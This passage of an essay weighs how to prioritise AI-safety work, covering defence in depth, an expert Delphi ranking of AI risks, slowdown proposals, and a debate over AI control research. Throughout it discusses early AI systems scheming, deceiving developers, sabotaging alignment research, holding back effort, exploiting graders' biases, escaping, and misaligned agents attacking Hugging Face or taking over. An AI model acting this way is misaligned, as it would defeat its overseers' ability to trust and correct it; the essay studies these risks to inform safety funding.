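They conclude that a large budget should usually go to all three layers, because the easiest improvements in a layer come first and later ones cost more. Suppose the first halving of a layer's chance of failure costs $10 million for prevention, $15 million for response and $25 million for resilience, and each further halving in the same layer costs twice as much as the one before. A budget of $10 million should then all go to prevention. With $70 million, halving prevention's chance of failure three times (10 + 20 + 40) would cut extinction risk to an eighth. Halving it twice and halving the chance of failure of each of the other two layers once (10 + 20 + 15 + 25) would cut extinction risk to a sixteenth for the same money.

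Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that the case for defence in depth depends on a fairly large budget and on each further halving in a layer costing more than the last. If every halving in a layer cost the same, the whole $70 million should go to prevention. They leave out how the layers affect one another and how to divide money between different risks.

The last layer looks weak against an AI takeover. A pandemic might miss people on submarines or remote islands, but a hostile AI system could look for survivors and plan around their shelters. If *e* is close to 100% and hard to reduce, most of the money for this pathway should go to preventing a takeover or stopping one early. The ranking also depends on what the funder counts as catastrophic. Prevention stops some disasters that would never have become global, which matters a lot to a funder who counts every large loss of life but little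 to one concerned only with extinction.

### What do experts rank highest?

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. The anonymous Delphi study ran for three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk was rated by between 34 and 163 people.

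For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophic, covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this twice, once assuming that organisations and governments would add no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts.

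| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The five categories with the highest average severity were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, centralisation of power, and false information. Dangerous capabilities could do harm through misuse, misalignment or accident, so the category overlaps with several others. Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10% with pragmatic measures in place.

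The panel ranked the same risks somewhat differently when each expert chose the three that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by centralisation of power with 23.5%. Overreliance on AI came eighth on this list but only twentieth by severity. The experts may have worried more about risks outside their own field, or cared about something the severity scale didn't capture.

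The last two columns of the table are an unreliable measure of the value of safety work. The chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics, meaning a race to release AI systems, falls by nearly 60%, compared with around 40% to 50% for the other four. But Saeri and colleagues left "pragmatic" deliberately vague, so one expert may have imagined a treaty and another a few company policies. They also say that comparing the scenarios can't separate how tractable a risk is from how high it was to begin with.

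They also warn that they didn't ask which measures would work, what those would cost, or how hard each risk is to reduce. Their ranking covers only importance, and the choice of panel may have skewed it. The panelists were AI risk specialists, many of whom may have taken part because they were worried, and specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme events than forecasters with good records do. A separate Delphi study of possible measures, which Saeri and colleagues propose, would be more useful to a funder.

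A list of 24 separate risks also doesn't show which steps they share. A race between companies rarely kills anyone directly, but it could make the release of a misaligned model, theft and misuse all more likely. If so, slowing the race would reduce several risks, and a ranking that treats each risk separately would understate its value. Saeri and colleagues make a similar argument for safeguards at AI developers, since one model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons.

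### Four answers to what should come first

People who accept all this arithmetic can still rank the work very differently, because they disagree about the numbers that go into it.

Some people rank technical work on the first very powerful AI systems highest. They expect companies to build these systems soon regardless, so they want methods that a company in a hurry could use. For this ranking to hold, much of the risk must also come from these early systems or depend on how people use them to prepare for later ones. The ranking would look much weaker if companies had good methods and declined to use them.

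Others would rank slowing or stopping the development of more powerful systems first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) favours slowing it. He thinks AI began to advance drastically faster in the summer of 2026 because it was helping to build its own successors. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

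Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He thinks researchers can learn a lot from current models, so an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for alignment. He proposes placing outside evaluators in every leading company, then setting common limits among companies in democracies, then attempting a global agreement. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

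Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that this isn't nearly enough. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and plans for advanced AI. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so China would have to slow down too. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the United States was serious, then try very hard to negotiate a deal. The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also favours an international halt.

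Much of this disagreement is about how quickly extra time reduces risk. Suppose the risk is 20%. If each extra year of research halves it, two years bring it down to 5%. If each year removes only a tenth of the remaining risk, two years bring it to about 16%, and getting to 5% takes more than 13 years. A slowdown by one country might last two years but not 13. Neither Amodei nor Lifland gives a rate, though one could try to estimate it from how much safer each year's research has made new models.

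Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who describe AI as a "normal technology", put resilience first. They doubt that anyone can keep a widely useful capability from spreading, and the short lag between closed and open-weight models supports that doubt. They also expect AI's effects to spread over decades because organisations adopt new tools slowly, which would give society time to strengthen its defences and learn from failures. But their ranking would be badly wrong if an AI system could take over before anyone had a smaller failure to learn from.

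A fourth group would start with institutions and the concentration of power. They expect people to lose influence even if every AI system does as it is told, as in the gradual disempowerment argument, so better alignment could simply make a few owners more powerful. Better institutions would also help with other risks. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that bad governance can weaken all three layers of defence without directly killing anyone. They also warn that one disaster can weaken the defences against another. In their example, a terrorist attack at one airport diverted flights to another, where congestion prevented the usual separation of taxiing planes from those taking off. Two planes then collided on the runway in the deadliest accident in aviation.

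In the Delphi study, pragmatic measures reduced the estimated chance of catastrophe from centralisation of power by only about 40%, the smallest relative fall of the five in the table. This could mean that the problem needs much stronger measures, such as competition policy and labour protections, or equally that it is less tractable than the others. The study can't show which is right, because the experts didn't rate any particular measure.

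Some of these disagreements rest on a more basic one about what AI is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 researchers and engineers and found that their beliefs formed two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a tool that its users can control and turn off, while people in the other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), AI safety researchers gave an average rating of 1.3 to the claim that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and academics gave it 2.9.

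The least worried people were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Of everyone surveyed, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew it only by name. Learning about the arguments may make people more worried, or worried people may be more likely to read about them. The sample is small, with about ten safety researchers, and about 90% of the people Field contacted didn't respond. The answers predate the Hugging Face break-in, so some might be different now. Even so, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which suggests that many disagree more about how large the risks are than about whether to work on them.

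### Is control aimed at the right part of the risk?

The people who disagree about control research all want more technical work. Wentworth (2025), in *The Case Against AI Control Research*, argues that control research deals with a fairly small part of the risk, namely early powerful systems that deliberately deceive their developers. He considers 2% to 20% a sensible estimate of the chance that such a system schemes successfully. But he expects most of the danger to come from later systems that are far more capable than people, and control researchers mostly don't expect their methods to work on those.

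In the sequence of events that Wentworth considers typical, a company asks an early AI system how to align a much more powerful one. The system produces research that looks good but is wrong, which he calls "slop". The staff can't tell, because they don't understand the problem well and can't safely build the more powerful system to check. They believe they have a solution, build the more powerful system, and lose control of it. Measures to stop deliberate sabotage wouldn't prevent this, because nobody is scheming.

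Buck Shlegeris, a leading proponent of control, replied that Wentworth had described its main limitations reasonably well. He still didn't see why control should get less than, say, 20% of all AI safety research effort. Preventing early systems from escaping or sabotaging research seems clearly useful to him, though he hasn't tried to estimate in detail how much it would reduce the risk. He also counts getting useful research out of scheming systems as part of control, and thinks some of the methods would probably help with moderately superhuman systems.

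A commenter on Wentworth's post put the risk from early systems at 10% and the risk from later ones at 99%. The commenter said a billion dollars for control would cut the early risk to 5%, and a billion for alignment would cut the later risk to 98%.

| Extra spending | Chance of surviving early systems | Chance of surviving later systems | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1% | 0.90% |
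| $1 billion on control | 95% | 1% | 0.95% |
| $1 billion on alignment | 90% | 2% | 1.80% |

Alignment adds 0.9 percentage points and control only 0.05, so the next billion does 18 times as much good if spent on alignment. The commenter concluded that both were worth billions and that the numbers therefore weren't a case against control, but when the budget is limited, the same numbers support Wentworth.

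Either stage can be fatal on its own, so halving the larger risk usually matters more than halving the smaller one. Halving either would have the same value if every step had to happen before there was harm. If the early risk were 20% and the later one 5%, control would come first, because halving the early risk would raise the chance of survival from 76% to 85.5%, while halving the later one would raise it only to 78%.

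The calculation also treats the two stages as independent, which they may not be. Another commenter on *The Case Against AI Control Research* suggested that control could be five to ten times less important than dealing with slop and still be a necessary part of the plan. Suppose there is a 30% chance that early systems would sabotage the alignment research and make it worthless, that control would prevent this, and that the calculation's other numbers stay the same. Spending a billion on alignment alone would then raise survival from 0.90% to 1.53%, and adding a billion for control would raise it to 1.90%. Control would add 0.37 percentage points, which is more than half of the 0.63 points from alignment, rather than an eighteenth of alignment's gain.

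Whether control deserves that much depends on why AI research on alignment would go wrong. Wentworth expects honest-looking mistakes. He points out that AI does best in subjects like mathematics and programming, where people can easily check the answers, and he expects it to keep producing slop where they can't. Training makes this worse if graders have predictable biases, because the system learns to satisfy those biases. The 44 incidents that METR documented make deliberate misbehaviour harder to dismiss, but they don't show that it is the bigger danger.

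Researchers could roughly test this by giving AI systems difficult problems whose answers are known but unpublished, having experts judge the results without seeing those answers, and counting how often convincing work was wrong. They could then look for signs that a system could have done better but held back. If most failures were honest mistakes, that would favour work on checking AI research over work on stopping sabotage.

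Both sides also face the objection that companies could use methods for getting more useful work from AI to build more powerful systems faster. Shlegeris says this isn't necessarily wrong, but that it applies to almost anything that gives developers more options. Another worry is that control might prevent small disasters that would otherwise frighten people into being careful. Shlegeris replies that alignment work could do the same, and that control might catch a system trying to cause harm, which would give a warning without the disaster.

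About eight months after the exchange, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found their central disagreement but hadn't argued it out. Wentworth expects scheming by early systems to be unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

### Short timelines, political will and personal skills

A safety project can only reduce a danger if it is finished before the danger arrives. Suppose one project takes a year and would reduce the risk by 1 percentage point, while another takes five years and would reduce it by 3. If there is a 90% chance that dangerous systems are more than a year away, the first project reduces the risk by 0.9 points on average. The second does better only if there is more than a 30% chance that those systems are more than five years away. People who expect dangerous systems soon therefore tend to favour methods that companies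 can use now, while people who expect them later can justify building institutions or training new researchers.

Short timelines also change which technical work is worth doing. One commenter on Wentworth's post argued that if AI far beyond human ability arrives within ten years, people alone probably won't have worked out how to align it. Success would then depend on new ideas from earlier AI systems, so it would matter a great deal whether anyone could trust those ideas. Shorter timelines could therefore strengthen the case both for control and for Wentworth's concern about slop.

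The value of a political project is easy to confuse with the value of the outcome it seeks. Suppose an international deal would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 5%, while a technical project would certainly cut it from 20% to 18%. The deal would cut the risk by 15 percentage points and the technical project by 2, but a group campaigning for the deal can only make it more likely. To match the technical project, the group would have to raise the chance of a deal by more than 13 percentage points, which is a lot for one organisation.

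That comparison can change quickly. When leaders have just had a fright and are looking for a plan, a small group with a good draft may have a large effect, though the same draft might have gone unread a year earlier. Lifland's plan also allows for political will to fail. If the negotiations don't work and China seems determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China, while looking for ways to slow China down. Someone following this plan would need to prepare the negotiations and the fallback's technical work at the same time, since it would be too late to begin the technical work after the negotiations had failed.

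Amodei argued in November that the risk has no fixed size, because it depends on what AI companies and governments choose to do. This is a good reason not to rank safety work by a single estimate of the chance of doom. But it leaves open how easily anyone else can change those choices. A researcher inside an AI company may be able to change a training decision next month, while an outsider with the same idea may need years to persuade anyone to listen.

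A ranking of where to spend money can also be a poor guide to where a person should work. Suppose another year of average work on alignment is worth three times as much as a year of average work on DNA screening. A biologist who would be five times as productive as the average person in screening, but only average in alignment, should work on screening. Very few people can be equally good at training AI models, negotiating treaties and running a hospital's emergency planning, so telling them all to enter the top-ranked field would waste much of their skill, unless they could learn the new skills quickly enough to catch up.

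### When is a mixture better than the best guess?

Uncertainty about which kind of safety work matters isn't by itself a reason to split funding. Suppose a funder has $100 million and thinks there is a 60% chance that only technical work matters and a 40% chance that only work on institutions does. Suppose also that every $50 million spent on the kind that matters removes 2 percentage points of risk. Putting everything into technical work then removes 2.4 points on average, while splitting the money evenly removes 2.0, so the funder should put it all into technical work.

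Now suppose the first $50 million spent on the right kind of work removes 3 points and the second $50 million removes only 1. Putting everything into technical work still removes 2.4 points on average, but splitting the money removes 3.0. Splitting is better because the first money spent in each field funds the best opportunities. The more confident the funder is about which kind of work is right, the faster returns have to fall before a split makes sense.

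These are reasons for the field as a whole to have a mixture, but a small donor doesn't need to copy it. If others already spend nearly everything on technical work, the donor can do the most good by giving the whole amount to whatever they have left out. The best use of a donation depends on where total spending is furthest from the right mixture, so donors who don't know what others are funding may all fill the same gap.

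A mixture works especially well when one kind of work makes another more valuable. Extra time from a slowdown is worth little if nobody uses it for research or better defences, as Amodei's objection to the 2023 proposals implies. Research may also be worth little if companies build the dangerous systems before it is ready. A funder who supports both could achieve more than the two would achieve separately. But when two projects work against each other, such as a campaign to publish model weights and one to keep them secret, splitting the money may pay for both sides of an argument.

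Some work also achieves almost nothing until it reaches a certain size. A DNA screening law that leaves out a few large suppliers may do little more than shift orders to them, and a laboratory trial with too few participants can't detect the uplift it was designed to find. If such a project is worth doing, it is better to fund it fully and drop something else than to give ten such projects a tenth of what each needs.
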